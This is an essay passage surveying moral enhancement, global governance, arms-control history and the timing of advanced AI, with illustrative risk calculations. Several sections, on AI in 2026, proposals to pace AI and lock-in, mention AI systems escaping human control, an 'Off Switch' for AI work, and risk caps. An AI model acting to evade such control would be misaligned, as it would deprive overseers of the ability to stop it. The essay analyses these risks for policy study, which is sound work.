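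Harris would rely on reason and knowledge instead. He argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. Kindness does not stop an incompetent person from causing a disaster, but better thinking might. While humanity waits for moral enhancement, people also die of diseases that faster science could have cured.

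Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it, as Harris admits. They claim only that moral improvement is necessary, so they can accept that humanity also needs competence. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether moral improvement and competence can be separated so neatly, arguing that anyone who tries to improve a person's thinking must also aim partly at moral goods.

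The debate later turned to what counts as a moral enhancement. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) discusses the difference between a treatment that ensures better morals and one that only makes people more motivated to be moral. This difference matters because stronger motivation alone would not make a fanatic any safer.

In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2015) warns against trying to make people morally better by biological means. He accepts that people with the moral outlook of the environmentalist Rachel Carson might respond better to climate change, but no pill is likely to produce that outlook directly. It would have to strengthen some of the feelings and abilities behind moral judgement, and Agar fears that this would upset the balance between them. He concludes that attempts at large improvements will almost inevitably make people morally worse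 in some ways.

*Reply to commentators on Unfit for the Future* (2015) is more specific about which traits Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen, namely altruism and the sense of justice. By altruism they mean both imagining what it is like to be somebody else and caring about that person's well-being for its own sake. This answers the charge that a treatment might produce empathy without concern. They concede that how far to strengthen altruism is controversial, which is close to Agar's worry.

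Savulescu and Persson acknowledge a further difficulty, which they call the bootstrapping problem. The people who develop and choose the treatments will be the same flawed people who need them. Savulescu and Persson still think the danger is serious enough to justify the research, though they admit there may be no realistic solution.

### Wisdom without biology

In *An Unfit Future*, Coyne (2018) argues that the ecological crisis is more complex than Persson and Savulescu suppose and that moral enhancement puts more at stake than they claim. Coyne draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who raised the problem of outsized power decades earlier but did not propose altering human biology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with people who lived near one another in place and time, whereas modern technology affects distant generations. He thought people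 have a duty to preserve the conditions for a genuinely human life, and that when the stakes are high enough they should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones.

For Jonas, ethics keeps pace with power if people can foresee consequences as far ahead as their actions reach, and act on what they foresee. Governments come close to this standard in a few fields. The American safety rules for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain cover up to a million years. Climate policy falls well short, since governments seldom set targets beyond this century, while much of the warming from today's carbon dioxide will last for thousands of years. Jonas also gives bad forecasts more weight than good ones, but this, like the special weight that Persson and Savulescu give to catastrophe, offers no guidance when acting and refraining could both end in disaster.

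Ord also thinks that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, but *The Precipice* puts survival first. He argues that humanity should reach existential security and then enter the "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they commit to one. Most of the moral progress could then come after the danger has passed. During the dangerous period, the measure of success is the level of risk, which Ord wants to keep within a budget for the whole future. The long reflection would need a different measure. Agreement would be an unreliable one, because people can agree when somebody has persuaded or frightened them into it.

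The physicist Max Tegmark describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he says that humanity has usually won by learning from its mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire and the seat belt after the car. This approach may not work for nuclear weapons or very advanced AI, because a single mistake could be catastrophic.

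One way to measure Tegmark's race is by the time between a dangerous invention and an effective safeguard. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, 73 years later. For an invention that could end civilisation, the safeguard has to come first. A society can be wise by this measure without being especially kind, since its engineers may install safeguards only because the law requires them.

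Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes up Sagan's image in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He doubts that humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. He fears, among other things, that AI will give a disturbed loner the skills of an expert. At present, making a biological weapon takes years of training, and people disciplined enough to complete it seldom want to kill on a large scale. In Sotos's terms, AI could increase the number of capable actors, and the newcomers could be more dangerous, on average, than existing experts.

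Amodei's remedies make few moral demands on ordinary people. He wants developers to give AI systems good values, examine their inner workings and block requests for help with biological weapons, and he wants governments to require openness from developers and restrict exports of advanced chips. To keep pace, each safeguard would then have to work before AI reaches the ability it is meant to control. Outside testers could check this for one ability at a time, but a developer that hopes to sell its next model has an interest in hearing that the safeguards are ready.

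## Can institutions keep pace with destructive capability?

Some writers think rules and organisations can keep people safe from destructive technology, whatever people's moral character. Societies usually handle a seller's conflict of interest in a similar way, by appointing an inspector the seller can't dismiss rather than trying to make sellers more honest. This approach requires less change in human nature than moral enhancement does, but the rules would have to bind governments as well as individuals.

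### The same people under better rules

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell argue that human morality is flexible even though it evolved in small groups. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of certain water fleas, which develops only where predators are likely. On their account, people turn against outsiders when they grow up among signs of threat, such as infectious disease, scarcity, or propaganda about a dangerous enemy. Institutions can remove many of these signs. Courts settle disputes peacefully, markets reward people for dealing with strangers, and vaccination and clean water reduce disease.

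As evidence that institutions work, Buchanan and Powell point out that Britain abolished its slave trade and then slavery, at considerable cost, and that developed democracies almost never fight each other, though scholars dispute why. They also say that the threat of punishment improves behaviour far more than oxytocin does, in laboratory games and in ordinary life.

Their best argument is that a programme of biological enhancement would depend on the same kind of institutions that its advocates consider too weak to prevent a catastrophe. To prevent one, the programme would have to reach whole populations quickly, including those of autocracies, and even terrorist groups. That would take international agreement, strong enforcement and wide public consent.

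Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, reply that punishment only redirects selfish motives. They grant that people in rich countries would do more about climate change if the law punished them for doing too little, but argue that voters who care little about distant or future people are unlikely to support such a law. They don't think biomedical enhancement is enough on its own either, and their earlier paper, *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, describes it as one part of an approach that also includes cultural and social measures.

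Persson and Savulescu also mention the American West, which changed from a wild frontier into a civilised society in about a century. They doubt that its people changed fundamentally, and conclude that a society can become civilised without becoming morally better. If they are right, this supports the case for institutions, because life became safer without any great change in character. More troublingly, they also suspect that hostility to outsiders survives peaceful times, in which case institutions would have to keep threats away permanently. Buchanan and Powell admit that the necessary reforms may come too late to avert catastrophe.

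### A small temptation for everyone

In Bostrom's example, a profitable act ruins civilisation if half of humanity does it. Rules can do much more than kindness to prevent this. Bostrom guesses that half of humanity would do it even if it saved each person less than 1 per cent of their yearly income. He bases this low guess on how little most people donate to global charities, although people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

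Let t be the share of a year's income that a destructive act must save before half of people would commit it. If t is 1 per cent and greater altruism doubles it, civilisation gains protection only when the act saves between 1 and 2 per cent. Suppose instead that people stay as they are, but a law takes 40 per cent of a year's income from anyone caught, and the police catch half of offenders. The average penalty is then 20 per cent of income. If people weigh it like any other cost, t rises to 21 per cent.

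| Saving from the act (X) | People as they are | Twice as altruistic | As they are, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | safe | safe | safe |
| 1.5% | ruin | safe | safe |
| 5% | ruin | ruin | safe |
| 20% | ruin | ruin | safe |
| 30% | ruin | ruin | ruin |

Nobody knows X in advance. If it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 per cent as between 10 and 100 per cent, doubling altruism averts ruin in about 15 per cent of the dangerous cases, and the penalty averts it in about 66 per cent. Even if the police caught only one offender in ten, the penalty would avert ruin in about 35 per cent of those cases.

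The law can be this lax because ruin requires billions of offenders. The authorities can punish people afterwards and let some escape, whereas to stop a lone attacker they would need to watch everyone all the time.

The difficulty is getting governments to pass the law. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people that bans the act gives up everything its citizens save by doing it, but prevents only about 1 per cent of the damage. Every government would therefore prefer the others to ban it. Altruism may help in a way the table leaves out. Bostrom notes that slightly kinder people might be more willing to support strong institutions.

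### Who governs the governments?

Bostrom argues for effective global governance partly because good policing at home doesn't stop governments from attacking each other. It may make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Institutions can therefore increase destructive capability as well as restrain it.

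A strong enough world authority could solve even the "safe first strike" problem simply, by ordering every state to dismantle the weapon and inspecting as intrusively as necessary. It could also deal with a state that refused to police its own citizens closely enough, perhaps out of respect for privacy.

The authority Bostrom has in mind would need only narrow powers. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the most dangerous technologies and manage the worst shared environmental problems, but it could leave other matters to states. He says that, in theory, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough. He presents this as one reason for stronger governance and leaves open whether the dangers of such power outweigh it.

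In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that security requires avoiding the extremes of anarchy and hierarchy, and that technology has enlarged the area over which people have to avoid both. In the nuclear age, that area is the whole world. He sees the founding of the United States as a high point in the tradition of avoiding both extremes. He wants a form of world government in which states would bind one another through shared laws, divided powers and strong arms control bodies, so that none could attack the rest and no central authority could dominate them all.

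Deudney fears that a world state with a monopoly of force could kill its own citizens with nobody able to stop it. He also thinks such a state is unnecessary. National governments acquired much of their power to deal with foreign enemies. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could deny it that power from the start.

Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, shares Deudney's view that nuclear weapons and fully independent states are a fatal combination in the long run, but thinks mutual restraint is too weak a remedy. A world government that didn't control all the nuclear weapons could not force a nuclear power to obey it. Craig also expects illiberal nuclear states to reject Deudney's institutions as disguised American domination. They would accept only an authority that could guarantee everyone's disarmament and that no single country controlled. This is a serious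 objection to Deudney, but it makes Craig's own world state look even harder to reach, since nuclear powers would have to surrender more to it than to Deudney's institutions.

### What the record shows

The United States came closest to offering international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, when it was the only country that had them. An American government report proposed transferring atomic materials, facilities and knowledge to a United Nations commission in stages. According to Craig, the discovery of Soviet spying then persuaded President Truman that the plan was too risky. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. Under his version, the United States would give up nothing until full inspection was in place, and the Security Council could punish violators without any country having a veto. The Soviet Union already had a secret bomb project,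 so accepting the plan would have exposed it to punishment. It abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of the year, and the plan never took effect.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Later treaties and the end of the Cold War helped reduce that number to roughly 12,000, still enough to kill a large part of humanity. Bostrom estimates that nuclear arms have cost well over $10 trillion. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026.

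Rules have been more effective at limiting the number of nuclear states. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Five years later, governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and international inspectors now check that members without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in civilian use. Only nine states have the bomb today, though alliances and American pressure also helped keep the number low.

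The absence of nuclear war also doesn't show that the rules work. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding such a war, though scholars such as Kenneth Waltz think the danger was always very low. If the pessimistic estimate is right, the superpowers avoided war in large part through luck.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would miss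 cheats and expose commercial and military secrets.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has been a great success. In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, and every country later joined. They have since ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

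### Why ozone was easier

Using CFCs resembled a version of Bostrom's tempting act in which the actor gains little. A few companies made most CFCs, and substitutes soon became available at a bearable cost. The Montreal Protocol reduced the gain further, because its members stopped trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it and paid poorer countries to switch. Bostrom imagines a worse case, in which CFCs had been far more useful to industry and had caused severe but delayed warming. The same treaty might have failed in that case.

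| | What a cheat gains | How others can detect it | Harm one cheat can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Power over rivals or protection from them | Inspectors and satellites can find most large plants | The loss of cities, or a nuclear war |
| Biological weapons | A weapon that is easy to hide | With difficulty, since vaccine makers use much of the same equipment | Possibly a pandemic |
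| CFCs | Slightly cheaper production | Measurements of the air | A short delay in the ozone layer's recovery |

The ozone treaty has even survived serious cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. A year later, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The damage was small because the ozone layer responds to the world's total emissions over decades.

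Disarmament leaves much less room for error. Craig reports that in 1946 the American military chiefs considered even a "99% guarantee" against cheating inadequate. Suppose that all nine nuclear states disarmed, and that each independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of secretly rearming. For any one state, the chance that none of the other eight rearmed would be about 92 per cent in the first year and 45 per cent over ten years. A government that thought a single hidden arsenal could be fatal would want to keep its own weapons.

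Bostrom allows that a greater danger might make governments more willing to cooperate. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on this, because a more powerful weapon may also give states a stronger reason to cheat.

### AI in 2026

AI gives states and companies strong reasons to break an agreement, as nuclear weapons do, but for now other countries can see some of what they are doing. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training the most capable systems takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes large projects easier to detect, though they warn that this could change.

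The newest AI agreements require little of the parties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, Axios and Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI, and the American side also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

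Some governments have binding rules for AI developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

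For a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue, while the European fine of 3 per cent is $600 million. Only the European fine is large enough to matter much, and even that may look cheap to a company that expects to win a race worth hundreds of billions. The European rules also can't stop a government from building a military system. No inspector currently has the right to enter AI laboratories in both the United States and China, so the world's arrangements for AI look more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the Montreal Protocol.

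Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere if they decide to. In their own judgement, today's light regulation carries a high risk of misuse and of losing control of AI systems. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt, but even people who oppose one could want the ability to impose it in an emergency.

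### Strong enough to act, weak enough to be safe

Any authority able to stop AI work or dismantle arsenals everywhere would itself be dangerous. Even Barnett and Scher give their preferred plan a medium risk of locking in something bad, such as a lasting global dictatorship. Bostrom also worries that a world government would be further from its citizens than any national one, and might become rigid or drift away from the public interest. Ćirković fears that totalitarian rule could create new enemies of civilisation, and a tyrannical world government could do the same.

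Deudney's divided powers would reduce the danger of tyranny but make it harder to act. Suppose an emergency measure needs the consent of five great powers, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. The measure passes only 33 per cent of the time. If three of the five are enough, it passes 94 per cent of the time, but three powers can then combine against the other two. Baruch's plan to abolish the veto faced the same problem, since the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted.

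A slow institution can still succeed if the danger grows slowly. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the signing of the Montreal Protocol, but ozone depletion was slow enough to allow that delay. Bostrom points out that a new weapon might leave much less time to put safeguards in place after everyone recognises the danger. There might be no time at all if governments can't explain the danger without teaching people how to cause it.

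Ćirković therefore objects that policing and global governance, as Bostrom describes them, take effect only after somebody has made the dangerous discovery. Ćirković proposes a map of dangerous research that would show how possible technologies depend on one another. He compares its makers to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without constantly watching every part because he knows how the parts work together. The comparison is a little too hopeful, because mechanics work on machines that already exist. But even a rough map could help governments decide which treaties to begin negotiating early.

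At technological maturity, institutions would no longer have to keep up with new discoveries. A mature civilisation would still need an authority that could detect even one violator and that its most powerful members were willing to obey. Neither requirement becomes easier to meet just because technology has stopped advancing.

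## Is it safer to hurry towards technological maturity or to slow down?

Even if a mature civilisation would be safe, today's civilisation has to survive long enough to become one. Hurrying shortens the period in which existing dangers, such as nuclear arsenals, could cause a catastrophe, but slowing down gives people more time to prepare for each new invention.

### Risks of waiting and risks of moving

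In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. State risks are ongoing dangers, such as nuclear arsenals, while step risks are one-off dangers, such as the launch of the first superintelligent machine. Waiting adds to state risks, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

Suppose the background state risk is 0.1 per cent a year and a safe superintelligence would end it. Delaying the launch by a year then improves the odds of survival only if it lowers the step risk, the risk from the launch itself, by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. If the step risk starts at 10 per cent, the break-even point is about 9.91 per cent.

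Now suppose safety research cuts that 10 per cent by a tenth every year. The first year of delay removes a full percentage point, about ten times the background risk it adds. Later years remove less, and after about 22 years, when the step risk is down to 1 per cent, further waiting adds more risk than it removes. The total risk, including 22 years of background risk, is then about 3 per cent instead of 10. If the background risk were 1 per cent a year, waiting would reduce the total risk for only about one year.

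*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the two kinds of risk using rough estimates. Its author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. Ord estimates that natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together carry an existential risk of about 0.3 per cent per century. On these figures, a year's delay prevents about 300 times as much risk as it adds, so delay would still be safer even if the guesses were far off. The stronger argument for speed is that a superintelligence might help to control other future inventions, such as engineered pathogens.

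These figures cover only existential catastrophes. A nuclear war that killed 15 per cent of humanity is more likely than one that permanently ruined humanity's prospects, so waiting adds more risk by Bostrom's lower threshold. But if superintelligence removed only half of the background risk, each year of waiting would add only half as much risk.

### How growth could lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply similar reasoning to technology in general. They point out that once any risky technology exists, a civilisation that stops developing keeps its present hazard rate for ever. This contradicts the assumption, common in earlier work, that stopping development would make a civilisation perfectly safe.

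In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and lasts 500 years, the chance of a catastrophe during that stage is 39 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 250 years and the chance falls to 22 per cent. Faster progress may still raise the yearly risk for a while, because the most dangerous stage arrives sooner. And if the danger never falls far enough for long-term survival to be possible, faster progress can't be relied on to prevent a catastrophe.

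As a society gets richer, it also has reason to give up more consumption to reduce risk, because extra consumption matters less to its people and they have more to lose.

Suppose, for illustration, that yearly well-being is the natural logarithm of income divided by $1,000, the income at which life is barely worth living. Suppose people value the whole future at 50 times their present yearly well-being. To cut this year's risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, people with $10,000 a year would give up about 11 per cent of a year's income. People with $100,000 would give up 21 per cent, and people with $1 million, 29 per cent.

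Together, these effects can produce what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Some economists describe an "environmental Kuznets curve", in which pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to pay for clean air. Existential risk could similarly rise with new technology until spending on safety brings it down. People who expect fast growth also value the future more, so they have reason to sacrifice more now.

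Whether risk falls far enough depends on a few parameters. In Aschenbrenner's original model, as Thorstad sets it out, the hazard rate is proportional to

C^ε / S^β,

where C is the output of consumer goods and S is the output of safety goods. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β how strongly safety goods lower it. If consumption doubles, safety output has to grow by a factor of 2^(ε/β) just to keep the hazard rate where it was. That means doubling if the exponents are equal, but growing eightfold if ε is three times β. Safety output can outgrow consumption only if workers and scientists keep moving into safety, and a society will choose this only if people's desire for more consumption weakens quickly enough. Aschenbrenner's 2019 version warns that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research yields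 less and less.

### When faster growth is more dangerous

Some risk comes from the act of developing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with a hazard rate proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the pace multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed for the same progress, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1).

| ζ | What it means | Total risk if the pace doubles |
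|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the level of technology matters | Halves |
| 1 | Each step carries the same risk at any speed | Stays the same |
| 2 | Hurried steps are more dangerous | Doubles |

The middle and bottom rows differ in whether running experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after another. It plausibly is if the first experiment would have taught people how to do the second safely.

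Faster technological progress can also end civilisation when safety measures improve with time instead of with technology. In a numerical version of one of their examples, the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year, and safety measures divide it by (1 + t)² after t years, however fast technology advances. If technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^0.5, civilisation has a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If technology advances faster and multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^1.5, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 14 per cent and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

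Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the latest version of their paper that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. The 2024 version argued for "sector-neutral" acceleration, their term for faster progress in everything at once. This argument gives little support to a race in AI alone, which could bring new dangers long before it brings the wealth or protective technology to deal with them.

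### Would societies really buy safety?

Thorstad thinks the curve is probably the best argument for expecting a time of perils, but he doubts it. His first objection is that risk in the original model comes from consumption, whereas the risks people fear most, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come from technology. In the later versions, the hazard rate depends directly on technology, which addresses this objection.

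He also objects that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could also push one towards the Earth, so Ord thinks research on such systems may be a bad idea. If enough safety work is dangerous in this way, spending more on it may not reduce risk much.

Thorstad's objection to the assumption of optimal spending is harder to answer. Protection against extinction is a public good, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also says poor coordination could keep risk from falling.

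Shulman, who is otherwise optimistic, made a related criticism in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original paper. He argued that fear of conquest can lead a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy can cancel the benefit of faster growth. Their model therefore describes how a well-governed world would act, and the actual world may act differently.

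Some evidence suggests that rich societies move towards safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy. But cheap solar power also makes money for its producers, whereas protection against a pandemic that may never come usually doesn't.

High risk may weaken the motive to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who take extinction seriously become more impatient, because the future they would be saving for may never arrive. If the risk is constant at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, so cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points gains about one year on average. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the same cut gains about five weeks. As in Thorstad's calculations, this holds only if the danger lasts, so whether a society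 believes it can escape the danger may affect how hard it tries.

### The order of inventions

Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, rather than simply choosing between faster and slower progress overall. He regards stopping all invention as unrealistic, and permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Buterin's defensive acceleration concentrates on speeding up protective technologies.

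The principle can matter even if people will eventually invent everything possible. Suppose a new weapon creates a 1 per cent yearly risk of devastation until a defence arrives. If the defence comes 20 years after the weapon, the risk over the gap is 18 per cent. If it comes two years after, the risk is 2 per cent, and if it comes first, there is no gap.

To improve the order of inventions, people need some idea of which ones are dangerous before they make them. Bostrom therefore modifies his urn of inventions so that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. He adds elastic bands between some of the balls, since one invention may lead to others. He also imagines many prospectors reaching into the urn at once. A scientist who holds back achieves little if another publishes the same result a month later.

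Even so, he thinks some choices are clear. Researchers should avoid laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to produce uranium for bombs in a small plant, and should promote better monitoring of disease outbreaks. DNA synthesis machines are a harder case because they help people make both medicines and pathogens. Delaying a dangerous invention can also help when nobody has a specific defence against it in mind, if societies are getting better at handling such inventions.

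If destruction keeps its advantage even at technological maturity, no adequate defence will exist, so hurrying cannot bring one sooner. Delaying the weapon in the example by 20 years would postpone the danger, but once it arrived, people would face a 1 per cent risk every year, with an even chance of devastation within 69 years. Bostrom accepts that the extra time would be valuable, and people could use it to strengthen policing and global governance. Those institutions would then have to provide lasting protection.

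### A century of progress in a decade

AI could make the order of inventions much harder to control. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by humans. Once AI does a large share of research, its growth rate would largely determine how fast total research effort grows.

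They compare the effect on human decisions to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They worry that people and institutions would fall behind, as in the example where safety measures follow the calendar, but they do not claim that such rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Superintelligent advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

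Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. Dangerous inventions could therefore arrive before the defences against them. For instance, AI might design a new pathogen quickly while doctors still needed months to test a vaccine. But the attacker would need some slow experiments too, because someone would have to build the pathogen in a laboratory.

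### Whose deaths count?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the standpoint of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing as well as disease.

In his basic calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any x below about 97 per cent is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If ordinary medicine alone could give people 400 years, the limit would be 71 per cent.

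His reasoning is the same as in the example of state and step risks, but the background risk now includes ordinary death. Because existing people have 40 years left on average, that risk is about 2.5 per cent a year instead of 0.1. If research lowers a 10 per cent step risk by a tenth each year, the first year of delay reduces the step risk by one percentage point but adds more than two points of background risk. Existing people would therefore live longest, on average, if the technology were launched at once. Someone concerned only with the survival of civilisation would wait 22 years, given the same technology and research.

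Bostrom finds that if people can wait for safer technology, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The delay is longest when safety work progresses slowly but steadily, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and adds too little safety if it is very slow. In many cases, he recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full use.

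The calculation is sound on its assumptions, but it includes deaths from old age, which don't count in the question about large-scale harm. It also gives no weight to future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this standpoint is correct. In another reply, he pointed out that voters and governments usually have narrower concerns, since they care relatively little even about living people in other countries. Governments may act on those concerns, but that doesn't justify exposing everyone to the risk.

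### Proposals to pace AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has listed four ways to slow or restrain a leading AI company:

- Stop improving the best models for a time and use all computing power to serve customers.
- Reserve computing power for other work, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research.
- Make the company do its AI research with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier.
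- Cap the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1 per cent a month, with outside assessors as judges.

In 2026, Dario Amodei also argued for slower progress, saying it could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) examines whether a company could obey such a cap without losing its lead. His model, dated November 2026, covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, so Gan allows 12 months of delay, or 30 months in total.

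Without new safety knowledge, the monthly risk from the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so research would have to halve the risk nearly six times to bring it down to the cap. On Gan's central assumption, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, or about 17 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, even 30 months devoted entirely to it would not be enough.

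Gan proposes doing safety research first and then developing AI along the original path. Computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can keep to that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In the least favourable case where this plan still works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

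The AI Futures Project's first option does much worse in this model, because a company that only serves customers learns nothing about safety. Its existing models remain a danger during the pause, and the next step is just as risky afterwards. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also assumes that the risk of a step depends on how far AI advances, not how fast. If hurried steps are more dangerous, slowing down would help even without extra safety research.

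Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Assessors enforcing a cap would also have to estimate the risk of an event that has never occurred. The suggested cap of 1 per cent a month would still allow a lot of risk. A company that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would create a 26 per cent risk of catastrophe, and three such companies would together create a risk of about 60 per cent.

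The main practical argument against slowing down is that a less careful rival may take the lead. Gan's model includes the rival only as a deadline, so it leaves out how the rival would react and what risks the rival's own systems would create. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that pacing is far too weak. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want governments to enforce a worldwide ban. If they are right about the risk, even a long ban makes sense. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting 50 years means accepting a total background risk of about 5 per cent, which is worthwhile if the time turns near-certain death into probable survival. But the ban would have to hold everywhere. If one country broke it after 30 years, the world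 would already have run a 3 per cent background risk, and a government willing to break the ban would be taking the most dangerous step.

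## Would the safe condition last?

The case for hurrying and the case for waiting both depend on a civilisation being able to keep whatever safety it gains, and a safety threshold requires this by definition. Very few human institutions have lasted even 2,000 years, but safety might have to last a million years.

### Institutions that do not age

Regimes have usually fallen because rulers died, heirs quarrelled, soldiers changed sides or enemies won. Some writers think advanced AI could remove these causes and keep a society stable for billions of years, an outcome they call lock-in. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, counts lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he could link only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not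 to a thorough technical report.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give a fuller account in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly. It would also make it feasible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

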